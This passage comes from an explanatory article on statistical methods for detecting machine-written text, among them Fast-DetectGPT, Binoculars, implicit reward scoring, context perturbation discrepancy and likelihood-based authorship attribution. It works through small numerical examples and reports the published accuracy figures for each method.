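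The alternatives therefore don't have to form a coherent sentence. Each is only a token that could have come at that point. Since they all share the same contexts, the program can score thousands in a single pass. Bao and colleagues draw 10,000 at each position by default.

The method allows two different models, a sampling model that proposes the alternatives and a scoring model that assigns their log-probabilities. If q stands for the sampling model's probabilities and p for the scoring model's, the score is:

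Fast-DetectGPT score = (log P(x) − μ) / σ

Here log P(x) is the log-probability of the text under the scoring model. The mean μ and the variance σ² are sums over all positions in the text. Each position contributes:

mean at one position = q(a) log p(a) + q(b) log p(b) + …

variance at one position = q(a) [log p(a)]² + q(b) [log p(b)]² + … − (mean at that position)²

These sums run over the whole vocabulary, so sampling is unnecessary. The exact calculation gave almost the same accuracy as 10,000 samples and was about 10% faster.

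DetectGPT took 79,113 seconds, or about 22 hours, on the news texts from the five models. Fast-DetectGPT took 233 seconds on the same type of processor, which gives the reported 340-fold speed-up.

### When one model does both jobs

If the same model samples and scores, p and q are identical and the formula becomes simpler. At each position, the mean log-probability of the alternatives is the entropy with its sign reversed. The log-probability of the text is its total surprisal with the sign reversed. The score is then:

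score = (total entropy − total surprisal) / σ = n × (average entropy − log-perplexity) / σ

The score is the average entropy minus the log-perplexity, divided by the standard deviation implied by the model's distributions. A positive score means the text was less surprising than expected.

To use the kettle answer as an example, we need a full distribution at every position. Suppose the model had three candidates for each of the first, third and fifth tokens, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. For the second token, it had two candidates with a probability of 1/4 each and eight, including "kettle", with a probability of 1/16 each. The fourth token has the same four candidates as before. The variance at each position is the average squared difference between a candidate's surprisal and the entropy.

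| Token | Surprisal (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| kettle | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| is | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| boiling | 2 | 1.75 | 0.69 |
| . | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Total | 10 | 9.25 | 2.44 |

The standard deviation is the square root of 2.44, or 1.56 bits. The score is (9.25 − 10) / 1.56 = −0.48, so the answer was about half a standard deviation more surprising than expected. Most of the gap comes from "kettle", which was one of the less likely candidates at its position. If the fourth token had been "on" and the other rows had stayed the same, the score would have been +0.16, but neither score is good evidence of whether the model wrote the answer.

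But the score depends on the text's length. A 500-token text with the same averages would have a total gap of −75 bits and a standard deviation of 15.6 bits, which gives a score of −4.8.

The same calculation can separate the contract from the story. Suppose each is 100 tokens long. The contract has a log-perplexity of 1.5 bits per token and an average entropy of only 1.4, because the model's predictions are confident throughout. The story has a log-perplexity of 4 bits per token and an average entropy of 4.4. With standard deviations of 14 and 20 bits for the whole texts, the contract scores −0.7 and the story scores +2. The detector now ranks the machine-written story as more suspicious than the contract, reversing the order given by log-perplexity alone.

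Bao and colleagues found this effect in news articles written by ChatGPT. The log-probabilities of individual tokens had an average standard deviation of 2.19, which fell to 1.63 after the program subtracted the expected value at each position. Much of the variation in raw log-probability had therefore come from the contexts rather than the author's choices.

Combining log-probability and entropy also detects a model's text far better than using either alone. When each of the five models scored its own text, average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.868 and entropy had 0.505, barely better than chance. Fast-DetectGPT, which combines them by using entropy as a baseline for the surprisal, reached 0.989.

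### Why a high score doesn't identify the author

Bao and colleagues report that machine texts typically scored around 3 and human texts close to 0. The machine score is puzzling at first, because the log-perplexity of a long text sampled from a model's unaltered probabilities converges on its average entropy. Such a text should therefore score about 0 if the same model also does the sampling and scoring for the detector.

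A typical score of 3 suggests that something, such as a low temperature or a rule that excludes improbable tokens, made the text more predictable than sampling from the unaltered probabilities would. A difference between the sampling and scoring models could also shift the scores. The experiments on sampling settings are consistent with the first explanation. When the five models generated text at a temperature of 0.8, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose from 0.989 to 0.9995.

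The one-sided threshold causes another problem. If A is both the sampling and the scoring model, A's own texts score about 0 on average, but a 100-token text from C scores about +4. A detector that flags high scores would therefore flag C's text before A's. A text scores high when it is more predictable than expected, which can happen even if the suspected model didn't write it.

### Fast-DetectGPT's results in 2023

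The headline claim was an improvement of about 75% over DetectGPT. With the source model as scorer, the new method raised AUROC from 0.955 to 0.989, closing about 75% of the gap between DetectGPT's score and a perfect 1.

The gain mattered more when the scorer was not the source model. Using GPT-J to sample and GPT-Neo to score, Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.968 on text from the five models, compared with 0.874 for DetectGPT with the same scorer. It also exceeded the 0.955 that DetectGPT averaged with full access to the source model. Sampling with GPT-J sometimes also helped when the source model was available. When the sampling and scoring models differ, the baseline is the cross-entropy between them rather than one model's entropy, a comparison that is also central to Binoculars.

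Bao and colleagues then tested text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which they could score only with other models. They had ChatGPT and GPT-4 write news articles, stories and answers to medical questions at a temperature of 0.8.

| Detector | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.936 | 0.821 |
| DetectGPT | 0.822 | 0.623 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.962 | 0.906 |

DetectGPT did worse than a simple threshold on average log-probability, the method it was meant to replace. One likely reason is that chatbot text tends to have low perplexity under many models, so average log-probability still works when the scoring model isn't the one that wrote the text. Local probability peaks may carry over less well from one model to another. Fast-DetectGPT did best of the three on both chatbots, but it beat average log-probability only modestly on ChatGPT.

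Fast-DetectGPT caught 87% of ChatGPT's stories at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 89% of GPT-4's stories, but only when Bao and colleagues allowed a false positive rate of up to 10%. Its accuracy rose steadily with passage length, as the square-root pattern in the kettle example suggests.

These figures describe the models of 2023. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.91 for Fast-DetectGPT on three newer sets of texts.

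Their own detector still subtracts an expected value and divides by a standard deviation, but it does this to a different quantity. They score each token twice with the same model, once with all the preceding text and once with only the preceding token. The difference measures how much the earlier context helped predict the token. They then subtract the difference expected under the model's own distribution, which equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions. That subtraction alone raised AUROC by 33 to 36 percentage points, so the expected value still matters a great deal, even where the original Fast-DetectGPT score does badly.

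### Shuffled sentences and repeated tokens

Two other detectors from 2026 look for signs of machine writing in how a model responds to a disturbance. *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) replaces DetectGPT's hundred rewrites with a single shuffle. It shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, or the words if the text has only one sentence, and uses GPT-Neo to calculate the perplexity before and after.

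La Cava and Tagarelli argue that models are good at making each sentence follow from the last but don't plan a whole text as people do, so shuffling should disrupt machine text more than human text. In their data, the perplexities of machine texts were similar before shuffling but varied widely afterwards, and they typically rose more than those of human texts.

Luminol-AIDetect combines the two perplexities in five ways, including their sum, difference and ratio. It compares each result with probability curves for human and machine texts of the same kind, then classifies the text by a vote of the five comparisons. On RAID, a benchmark with eight kinds of text and 11 source models, it flagged 0.1% of human texts and missed 3.1% of machine texts, while Fast-DetectGPT flagged 1.7% and missed 4.4%. Luminol-AIDetect did worst on scientific abstracts, where it missed 15% of the machine texts.

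La Cava and Tagarelli call the method zero-shot, but it needs labelled human and machine texts from each domain to fit its curves. The results also don't isolate the effect of planning. If shuffling raises a machine text's perplexity from 8 to 16 and a human text's from 20 to 28, both rise by 8, but the machine text's perplexity doubles while the human text's grows by a factor of 1.4. Some of the machine text's apparent fragility could therefore come from its lower initial perplexity.

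Nassif and Cooper, in *Telescope*, ask how likely the model would be to repeat the token it has just read. After "The kettle is", an ordinary perplexity calculation looks up the probability of "boiling". Telescope looks up the probability of a second "is". If that probability is 1/1024, the position contributes 10 bits. The score is the average over all positions:

Telescope score = −[log p(x₁ | x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁, x₂) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ)] / n

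In each term, the token before the bar repeats the last token after it. The program flags a text if the score is high, meaning that the scoring model gives immediate repetition an especially low probability.

Nassif and Cooper suggest that models pick up simple habits early in training and never lose them, so different models share traces of the same habits. As evidence, they scored text from successive training stages of Pythia-2.8B, an open model. The score rose sharply early in training and then levelled off. This shows when the pattern appears, but not why text from trained models would make repetition look less likely.

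The signal is mostly local. On one dataset, Telescope's AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.897 when the scoring model could use only the last token as context, while ordinary perplexity's fell from 0.991 to 0.761. Results also varied by genre. Averaged over 12 scoring models, Telescope reached 0.994 on ChatGPT's creative writing, compared with 0.950 for perplexity. On ChatGPT's news articles, perplexity did better, at 0.988 to Telescope's 0.905. Nassif and Cooper list poetry and some news among Telescope's weaknesses, since formulaic genres have their own patterns.

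## Why do some detectors compare two sets of probabilities?

A text's probability depends on the prompt, which a detector rarely has. An odd request can therefore make a model's answer look as surprising as human writing. To reduce this problem, some detectors calculate two sets of probabilities for the same text and compare them, so that anything that makes the text surprising in both has less effect on the score. Binoculars and the implicit reward model get the two sets from two language models, while context perturbation discrepancy gets them from one model with two amounts of context.

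### The missing prompt

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this difficulty the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and it wrote about Dr. Capy Cosmos, who studies black holes. A model can easily predict "capybara" and "astrophysics" from the request, but without it they are a strange combination. The paragraph's log-perplexity under Falcon was 2.20, well above the average for both the human and the machine texts in the study. A threshold on perplexity would classify it as human. DetectGPT also classified it as human, because its score of 0.14 was below the threshold of 0.17.

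A prompt can also make a text easy to predict. Almost any writer would continue "1, 2, 3" with "4, 5, 6", so the low perplexity of that continuation is no evidence that a machine wrote it.

*The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* measures how much having the prompts helps to detect news summaries written by Llama 2 7B Chat. With GPT-2 XL as the scoring model, average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.474 without the prompts, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.998 with them. The second figure overstates the benefit. Each prompt contained the article to summarize, and only the machine texts were scored with a prompt. A human summary would also be more predictable to a model given the article, so part of the improvement comes from providing extra context only for the machine texts. The figure of 0.474 doesn't have this problem, and it reflects the usual case, in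 which a detector doesn't have the prompt.

### How Binoculars works

Binoculars runs the same text through Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct. The two models must split text into the same tokens, because the calculation matches their probabilities token by token.

The instruct model provides the log-perplexity, its average surprisal on the tokens in the text. The second quantity needs both models. If p stands for the base model's probabilities and q for the instruct model's, each position contributes:

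cross-entropy at one position = −[p(a) log q(a) + p(b) log q(b) + …]

The average over all positions is the logarithm of the cross-perplexity. It is how surprised the instruct model would be, on average, if the base model had picked each next token while the preceding text stayed the same. The score is the ratio of the two averages:

Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

A low score suggests machine writing. The logarithms can have any base, since the units cancel.

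Suppose that after "The kettle is" the base model gives 1/2 to "on", 1/4 to "boiling" and 1/8 each to "hot" and "empty", as before. The instruct model prefers "boiling" and gives it 1/2, with 1/4 for "on" and the same 1/8 for the other two. The cross-entropy at this position is:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 1) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3) = 2 bits

If the next word is "boiling", its surprisal under the instruct model is 1 bit, half the expected 2 bits. "On" has the expected 2 bits, and "hot" has 3. Over a whole text, Binoculars averages the surprisals and the cross-entropies separately, then divides the first average by the second.

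The names of the two roles can be confusing. Hans and colleagues call the models the observer and the performer, and in their general description the observer computes the log-perplexity. In their experiments the instruct model does this, but *CrisisFake* (2026), which writes out the formula as the program computes it, calls that model the performer. The paper also notes that the program averages the cross-entropy over all positions but the surprisal only over those with a token to score. This difference in averaging should matter only in very short texts.

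### Why divide one by the other

The denominator estimates how surprising any continuation would be in that context. The table compares the capybara paragraph with an invented example of a routine email written by a person.

| Text | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's capybara paragraph | 2.20 | about 3.0 | 0.73 |
| A person's routine email | 1.50 | 1.55 | 0.97 |

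Hans and colleagues give the paragraph's log-perplexity and score, which together imply the 3.0. Dividing reverses the order given by log-perplexity alone, as subtracting the expected value did for the contract and the story. GPT-4's words are much less surprising than expected from their context, while the email's are about as surprising as expected.

This correction can't remove the whole effect of a missing prompt. When "capybara" first appears, nothing in the earlier text has made it likely for either model. The surprisal jumps, but the cross-entropy at that position doesn't, because it depends only on the predictions made before the word appears. In the test on summaries, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.877 without the prompts, far better than the 0.474 for average log-probability but well short of a perfect 1. *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* ran Binoculars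 on two versions of a small model called Phi-1.5 for lack of computing power, so some of the difference between the two detectors may come from the scoring models.

### Identical models and different ones

If the same model fills both roles, p and q are equal and the cross-entropy at each position becomes:

−[p(a) log p(a) + p(b) log p(b) + …]

When Binoculars uses the same model for both sets of probabilities, its score is log-perplexity divided by average entropy. Fast-DetectGPT with a single model compares the same two quantities by subtraction. A long text that the model samples from its unaltered probabilities would get a Binoculars score close to 1, because the text's log-perplexity approaches its average entropy.

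When the two models differ, the base model's text scores close to 1, because the denominator is exactly the surprisal expected from the base model's choices. Human texts also averaged about 1 in the experiments, so Falcon-7B is a workable stand-in for a human writer in this respect. Text from the instruct model can score lower. In the kettle example, the instruct model's entropy is 1.75 bits and the cross-entropy is 2 bits, so tokens drawn from the instruct model would score 1.75 / 2 = 0.875 on average. The same tokens would score 1 if the detector used two identical models. The second model therefore helps separate assistant-like text from ordinary text even when nobody has lowered the temperature.

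The experiments fit this account. The standard pair did slightly better than two copies of Falcon-7B on all three datasets. Hans and colleagues also trained Falcon-7B on instructions in stages and used the model from each stage as the second model. Detection improved at almost every stage and was best with the finished Falcon-7B-Instruct.

A detector's performance can depend heavily on which two models it uses and which role each one plays. *MOSAIC* (2024) tested Binoculars with Llama 2 7B and its chat version on RAID, the benchmark with 11 source models. The average AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.74 when the two models swapped roles.

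### The threshold and the 2024 results

Hans and colleagues chose a general threshold of 0.901 to maximize accuracy on a collection that was half human texts and half texts by ChatGPT, LLaMA-2-13B and Falcon-7B. When they tested a fixed threshold on ChatGPT's texts, they tuned it only on the texts from the other two models.

Binoculars is best known for detecting over 90% of texts from ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5) at a false positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000. The table shows the share of ChatGPT's texts that each score detected at that rate when computed with the Falcon models.

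| ChatGPT's texts | Perplexity alone | Cross-perplexity alone | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 86% | 56% | 93% |
| News | 65% | 4% | 95% |
| Student essays | 78% | 25% | 98% |

Perplexity alone had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all three sets, so the ratio could raise AUROC only slightly. The ratio's benefit appears when false positives have to be very rare.

Hans and colleagues read these rates off each dataset's curve of true against false positives, which amounts to choosing the best threshold after seeing the scores, instead of using the 0.901 threshold. In the news set, 0.01% of the 2,500 human articles is a quarter of an article, so the threshold had to flag none of them. Finding no false positives in 2,500 texts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.12%, twelve times the reported 0.01%.

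The detection rate also varied more than one would expect from the headline figure. Across nine test sets, including continuations by LLaMA-2-13B and Falcon-7B, the standard pair detected between 23% and 100% of machine texts at the same false positive rate, even though its AUROC was at least 0.997 on every set.

Binoculars' detection rate barely changed when Hans and colleagues told LLaMA-2-13B-chat to write like Carl Sagan, like a casual non-robotic person, or like a pirate. The pirate voice had the largest effect, lowering the rate by 1%.

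Binoculars performed less consistently on newer models. It caught about 90% of the GPT-4 answers in an existing public collection, but only 42% of the 129 new ones that Hans and colleagues generated in March 2024. It caught 97% of 129 answers from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. A detector can thus work well on one company's chatbot while working poorly on another's.

### The implicit reward model

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, also compare an instruct model with its base model, but they look only at the tokens that are in the text:

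score = log P(text under the instruct model) − log P(text under the base model)

A high score suggests that a machine wrote the text. In the kettle example, "boiling" adds 1 bit because the instruct model gives it twice the base model's probability. "On" subtracts 1 bit, and "hot" adds nothing. On average, a token drawn from the instruct model would add 0.25 bits, and one drawn from the base model would subtract 0.25. A strange topic should mostly not affect the score, since neither model has the prompt and both give "capybara" a low probability.

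The name comes from a theory about how developers make instruct models. They often train a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. They then adjust the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. If this process reached its exact optimum, the result would be:

P(text under the instruct model) = P(text under the base model) × e^(reward/β) / Z

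Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

reward = β × [log P(text under the instruct model) − log P(text under the base model)] + β log Z

Z depends only on the prompt, so if the prompt is always empty, the last term is the same for every text. Multiplying by β doesn't change the ranking. The difference between the two log-probabilities therefore ranks texts by the reward that the instruct model was trained to maximize. Liu and colleagues argue that this should detect text from many developers' chatbots, because the developers all train their models to earn high rewards. *ReMoDetect* (2024) had already found that a reward model scores chatbot text above human text, but its detector needed further training on human and machine examples.

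The theory may not be the main reason the method works. Liu and colleagues also tested three ordinary reward models as detectors, which averaged between 38 and 69 on a benchmark where the implicit version reached 92. If machine writing were marked by high reward, models built to predict reward should have done better. A simpler explanation is that the score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, with the instruct model representing chatbots in general and the base model people.

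The benchmark was DetectRL, which has texts by GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2 70B, some of them paraphrased or otherwise altered to avoid detection. Each average combines 13 results out of 100. Some are AUROCs and the others are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged texts that are really machine-written with the share of machine texts that the detector flags. With Llama 3.2 1B and its instruct version, the averages were:

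| Score | Model or models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | Instruct | 59.8 |
| Average log-probability | Base | 66.4 |
| Average log-probability | Instruct | 77.5 |
| Binoculars | Both | 87.7 |
| Implicit reward | Both | 91.8 |

Average log-probability scored 11 points higher with the instruct model than with the base model. Binoculars scored another 10 points higher, and the implicit reward beat Binoculars by about 4 points.

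That last gain depended on the choice of models. With Gemma 2 2B and its instruct version, the implicit reward averaged 77.1, compared with 77.8 for Binoculars. Across eight pairs, the implicit reward's average ranged from 69.7 to 91.8, and larger or newer models were not reliably better. Users of the method cannot tell in advance which pair will work.

The score is also a sum over tokens, so it grows with the length of the text. If each token of a machine text adds 0.1 on average, a 100-token text scores 10 and a 300-token text scores 30, so one threshold can't suit both. Liu and colleagues found that the best threshold changed roughly in line with length. *C-ReD* (2026) lists a related detector, LAPD, which puts the score on a standard scale. According to Tang and colleagues, LAPD gives more weight to surprising tokens and uses the base model's predictions to set the scale.

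### One model with two contexts

Context perturbation discrepancy is Tang and colleagues' own detector, which scores each token with and without the earlier context. If p stands for one model's probabilities with the full context and q for its probabilities with only the preceding token, then:

gain from context = log p(token) − log q(token)

expected gain = p(a) [log p(a) − log q(a)] + p(b) [log p(b) − log q(b)] + …

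score = (total gain − total expected gain) / σ

The standard deviation σ measures how much the total gain would vary if the model had drawn each token from p. A high score suggests that a machine wrote the text.

Suppose the model assigns the usual probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 to "on", "boiling", "hot" and "empty" when given the full context. Given only "is", it assigns them 1/16, 1/1024, 1/128 and 1/256. The earlier words therefore raise their log-probabilities by 3, 8, 4 and 5 bits. Weighting each gain by the word's probability under the full context gives an expected gain of 4.625 bits. The gain for "boiling" is 3.375 bits above this, because the word "kettle" makes it far more likely. The gain for "on" is 1.625 bits below it, because "on" could follow "is" in many sentences. A text gets a high score if the earlier context raises the log-probabilities of its words by more than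 the expected gain.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on three collections of unedited English texts. GEN has texts by eight open models, including Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS. *DetectRL-X* (2026) has texts by DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max. HART has texts by six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The values in the table are AUROCs, and all the detectors listed used Falcon-7B, its instruct version or both.

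| Detector | GEN | DetectRL-X | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, one model | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, two models | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Context perturbation discrepancy | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

At a false positive rate of 5%, Binoculars detected 24%, 9% and 86% of the machine-written texts in the three collections, while context perturbation discrepancy detected 80%, 66% and 93%.

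An AUROC below 0.5 means that a detector ranks human text as more machine-like than machine text more often than not. Five of the study's eight detectors scored below 0.5 on the same five source models in GEN. The most extreme case was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, whose texts were nearly always less probable under Falcon-7B than human texts. Average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.03 on them, compared with 0.78 on texts from the larger GPT-OSS-120B. The assumption that machine text is more predictable than human text therefore failed for the smaller model but held for the larger one. Context perturbation discrepancy had an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.96 for the larger one.

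To find out why, Tang and colleagues split the score into a part for the full context and a part for the short one. On GEN, the full-context part had an AUROC of 0.42, while the short-context part reached 0.93. Machine-written tokens were unusually hard to predict from the preceding token alone. On DetectRL-X, each part alone reached 0.72 and the two together reached 0.92, because subtracting one from the other removed much of the variation among texts of the same kind.

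The method still depends on its scoring model. Replacing Falcon-7B with Falcon-7B-Instruct lowered the AUROC on GEN from 0.94 to 0.80, mainly because human texts scored higher. Tang and colleagues chose the one-token context because it worked best on a separate part of GEN, although it also worked best on the other two collections. None of the source models is from 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method detects text from current chatbots.

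### Evidence of machine writing in general

Comparing two sets of probabilities reduces the influence of topic and prompt, an advantage over a fixed threshold on perplexity. But a second model doesn't always help. In Tang and colleagues' tests, adding one to Fast-DetectGPT improved the AUROC on GEN and HART but lowered it on DetectRL-X. A second model also takes more memory. Fast-DetectGPT with two models peaked at 28 gigabytes, compared with 16 for context perturbation discrepancy.

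None of these methods uses the probabilities of the model that wrote the text. Binoculars classified the capybara paragraph correctly without any information from GPT-4. Hans and colleagues call it a "machine-text detector" and interpret its score as indicating how likely a similar language model would be to generate the text. They suspect that it works on text from different developers' models because most models have nearly the same design and learned from much the same web pages.

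This helps a website find automated posts from any source, but it is less useful for showing that a particular model wrote a particular essay. If GPT-4 and Gemini are equally likely to produce texts that score 0.73, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and a score of 0.73 doesn't change the odds between them.

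## Can the probabilities show which model wrote a text?

Token probabilities can often show which of a few known models wrote a text, if someone can calculate the text's probabilities under each of them. They can't show on their own that a particular model wrote it, because text from a source outside that group may have the same probabilities. Related models, such as a model and a retrained copy of it, are especially hard to tell apart.

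### Three claims about authorship

The weakest claim is that a machine wrote the text. It requires only that machine writing in general scores differently from human writing under some model, which doesn't have to be the one that wrote the text. Binoculars supports this kind of claim.

Token probabilities can show which model on a list wrote a text only if they are available for every model on the list and the true author is one of those models. A comparison of five models will always rank one highest, even if a person wrote the text.

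The probabilities can support the claim that one particular model, and nothing else, wrote a text only if text from every other possible source would score measurably differently. The examiner has to rule out people, models missing from the list of candidates and models that no one outside a company has seen. A university makes this claim if it accuses a student of using one particular banned model.

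Radvand and colleagues have an attribution test for choosing among listed models and a detection test for a single suspected model.

### Choosing from a list

The attribution test suits an organization that approves some models and forbids others. It has three steps:

1. Score the text with every approved and every forbidden model.
2. Calculate the log-perplexity under each one.
3. Find the lowest value. If it belongs to a forbidden model, conclude that a forbidden model wrote the text. Otherwise, conclude that an approved one did.

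The test relies on Gibbs' inequality, by which a long text has its lowest average surprisal under its true source.

Two models' average surprisal per token is comparable only if they split the text into the same tokens. Suppose one model splits a text into 100 tokens with a total surprisal of 200 bits, and another splits it into 120 tokens with a total of 216 bits. The second model has the lower average, 1.8 bits compared with 2, even though it gives the whole text a lower probability. The proof avoids this problem by expressing both models' probabilities over one shared set of tokens.

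The test always selects a model from the list, even if none of them wrote the text. In the three-token example, if B wrote the text and the list contains only A and C, the test selects A, because B's text averages 1.899 bits under A and 2.654 under C.

### Testing a single suspect

The detection test needs only the suspected model:

1. Calculate the text's log-perplexity under the model.
2. Calculate the model's average entropy over the same positions.
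3. Attribute the text to the model if the two numbers differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, t.

Suppose model A is the suspected author, with an entropy of 1.157 bits and a tolerance of 0.3 bits. The test correctly rejects text from model B, whose log-perplexity is 0.742 bits above the entropy. It also rejects text from model C, whose log-perplexity is 0.412 bits below the entropy. A detector that flags every unusually predictable text, as Fast-DetectGPT does, would have accepted C's text as A's.

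But the test accepts text from source D, which never uses the third token, because the text's log-perplexity under A is also 1.157 bits. Adding the attribution test doesn't rule D out, since its text averages more bits under B (1.469) and C (1.632) than under A.

A small tolerance reduces false accusations but lets more of the model's own text go undetected. Radvand and colleagues recommend a small tolerance for disciplinary cases and a larger one for selecting texts for a person to review.

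### What the theorems guarantee

Radvand and colleagues prove that the error rates of both tests fall at least exponentially as the text gets longer. The proof bounds the same deviations between surprisal and entropy as the equipartition theorem, but with a much stronger inequality than Chebyshev's.

The guarantees assume that the examiner knows the probabilities the suspected model would have sampled from, including the effect of the prompt. They also assume that every token a source can produce has a probability above some floor. The attribution test requires the competing models to diverge by at least a fixed amount per token, averaged over the text. The detection test requires the other source's cross-entropy under A to differ from A's entropy by a fixed amount, which excludes sources like D.

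The bound on false positives covers only sources that satisfy that last condition. Nobody can check whether a particular student does, which weakens an accusation. The bound on missed texts doesn't depend on the condition.

For small tolerances, the bound on missed texts in the detection test is:

chance of missing A's text ≤ 2e^(−n(t/M)²), where M ≈ 8.16 × ln(vocabulary size)

With a vocabulary of 65,000 and a tolerance of 0.5 nats, this guarantees an error rate of at most 1% only for texts of at least about 173,000 tokens, the length of a long novel. A second version of the tests can guarantee the same error rate for much shorter texts. It treats every probability below 1 in 1,000 as 1 in 1,000 and corrects for the change. If the sources' scores are still one nat per token apart, 440 tokens are enough to choose between two models with at most 1% error, and 506 are enough for the detection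 test.

Radvand and colleagues consider one nat a common gap between human and machine text under a fixed scoring model. Two similar models may be much closer, and the required length grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a test that needs 440 tokens at one nat needs about 44,000 at 0.1 nats. Adding forbidden models has a smaller effect. Going from one to ten raises the length needed for the same guarantee at one nat from 440 to 660 tokens.

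These are worst-case guarantees, and the tests usually need far less text. But there is also a limit that no test can beat. If two models draw their tokens independently, the false positive rate and the miss rate must satisfy:

false positive rate + miss rate ≥ ½ × e^(−nD)

Here D is the divergence between the models in nats per token. If D is 0.01, the two rates add up to at least 18% for a 100-token text.

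### Results with open models

Radvand and colleagues tested attribution with four open models. Each model received the first 30 tokens of each of 500 news articles and 500 Wikipedia passages and wrote a 300-token version of each text. The researchers then treated each model in turn as the suspected author, with the other three as the alternatives.

| Suspected model | False positives, news | Missed, news | False positives, Wikipedia | Missed, Wikipedia |
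|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 14% | 0% | 10% |
| Falcon-7B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Qwen 32B | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The test was highly accurate except on Llama 3's texts. Radvand and colleagues attribute this to Llama 3's similarity to Llama 2, but that may be only part of the explanation. On news, the test missed essentially no texts by the other three models, so nearly all the false positives must have been Llama 3's texts. The test wrongly attributed as many texts to Falcon, which comes from a different developer, as to Llama 2. Differences in how the models split text into tokens could have contributed.

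The conditions were also close to ideal. The test had exact probabilities and the opening of each text, and the true author was always on the list.

The experiments on the detection test provide less evidence about which model wrote a text, because they compared each model's text only with human writing. At a false positive rate of at most 1%, the test caught at least 90% of the news articles and stories by Llama 3, Qwen 32B and GPT-NeoX Erebus, a model trained largely on fiction. On Wikipedia passages, it caught between 72% and 96%. These results don't show how often a test using Llama 3's score would also flag text by Qwen.

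Because the first 30 tokens of every text were human-written and shifted the scores, the experiments also used a one-sided version of the test, which flags a text if its log-perplexity is low enough relative to the entropy. Unlike the two-sided test, this version would accept text from source C as A's.

Radvand and colleagues varied the length of the continuations from 10 to 150 tokens. On news and stories, the detection rate typically came within two percentage points of its 150-token value after 20 to 30 tokens. Wikipedia passages typically required 50 to 100 tokens, probably because both people and models have fewer ways to continue a factual text.

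When the examiner can only sample from the model, results depend heavily on the kind of text. With 1,000 samples per token, the test detected 99% of Llama 3's stories but only 50% of its Wikipedia passages, compared with 100% and 87% using exact probabilities. For a 300-token text, a vocabulary of 65,000 and a 1% allowance for sampling error per model, the theorem for attribution by sampling requires more than 90 billion samples per token.

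To test detection on edited text, Radvand and colleagues used the RAID benchmark and scored every text with a small Falcon model that had written none of them. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught 82.5% of unedited machine texts, 74% of paraphrased ones and 49% of those in which a program had replaced words with synonyms. Because the same outside model scored texts from all 11 sources, these figures measure how well the score separates machine text from human text.

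### How models score one another's text

*Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model's score picks out its own text or machine text in general. Each of 15 source models continued the first 20 tokens of Wikipedia passages and stories. Each of 23 scoring models then had to separate 300 continuations from 300 human texts, using DetectGPT's comparison between a text and its rewrites.

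Many scorers did well on text from other models, so a model's score does not mark only its own writing. The best scorer overall was one of the smallest. The table compares the AUROCs of two models from OPT, a family of open models from Facebook. One has 125 million parameters and the other has 6.7 billion.

| Source of the machine text | Scored with OPT-125M | Scored with OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
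| OPT-6.7B | 0.87 to 0.89 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| ChatGPT | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Average over sources | 0.92 | 0.46 |

OPT-6.7B detected its own text well but did slightly worse than guessing on average across all sources. OPT-125M's AUROC was, on average, within 0.07 of what the source models achieved on their own text.

Mireshghallah and colleagues explain the difference by how each model scores human writing. OPT-6.7B predicts human text well, so it gives that text a high log-probability and a high curvature. It often scores text from smaller models no higher, and sometimes lower. OPT-125M gives lower scores to human text and clearly higher ones to text from models of its own size or larger. A scorer tended to rate machine text above human text only if the source model was at least as large as the scorer.

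Training had a similar effect to size. The researchers used Pythia models from six stages of training to score other models' text. The fully trained version was consistently the worst detector, and one of the intermediate versions was the best. Pythia-160M came within 0.05 of the source models' own results when it was 3% to 35% of the way through training. The researchers suggest that a partly trained model fits its training data less tightly, so a wider range of text looks as probable to it as its own.

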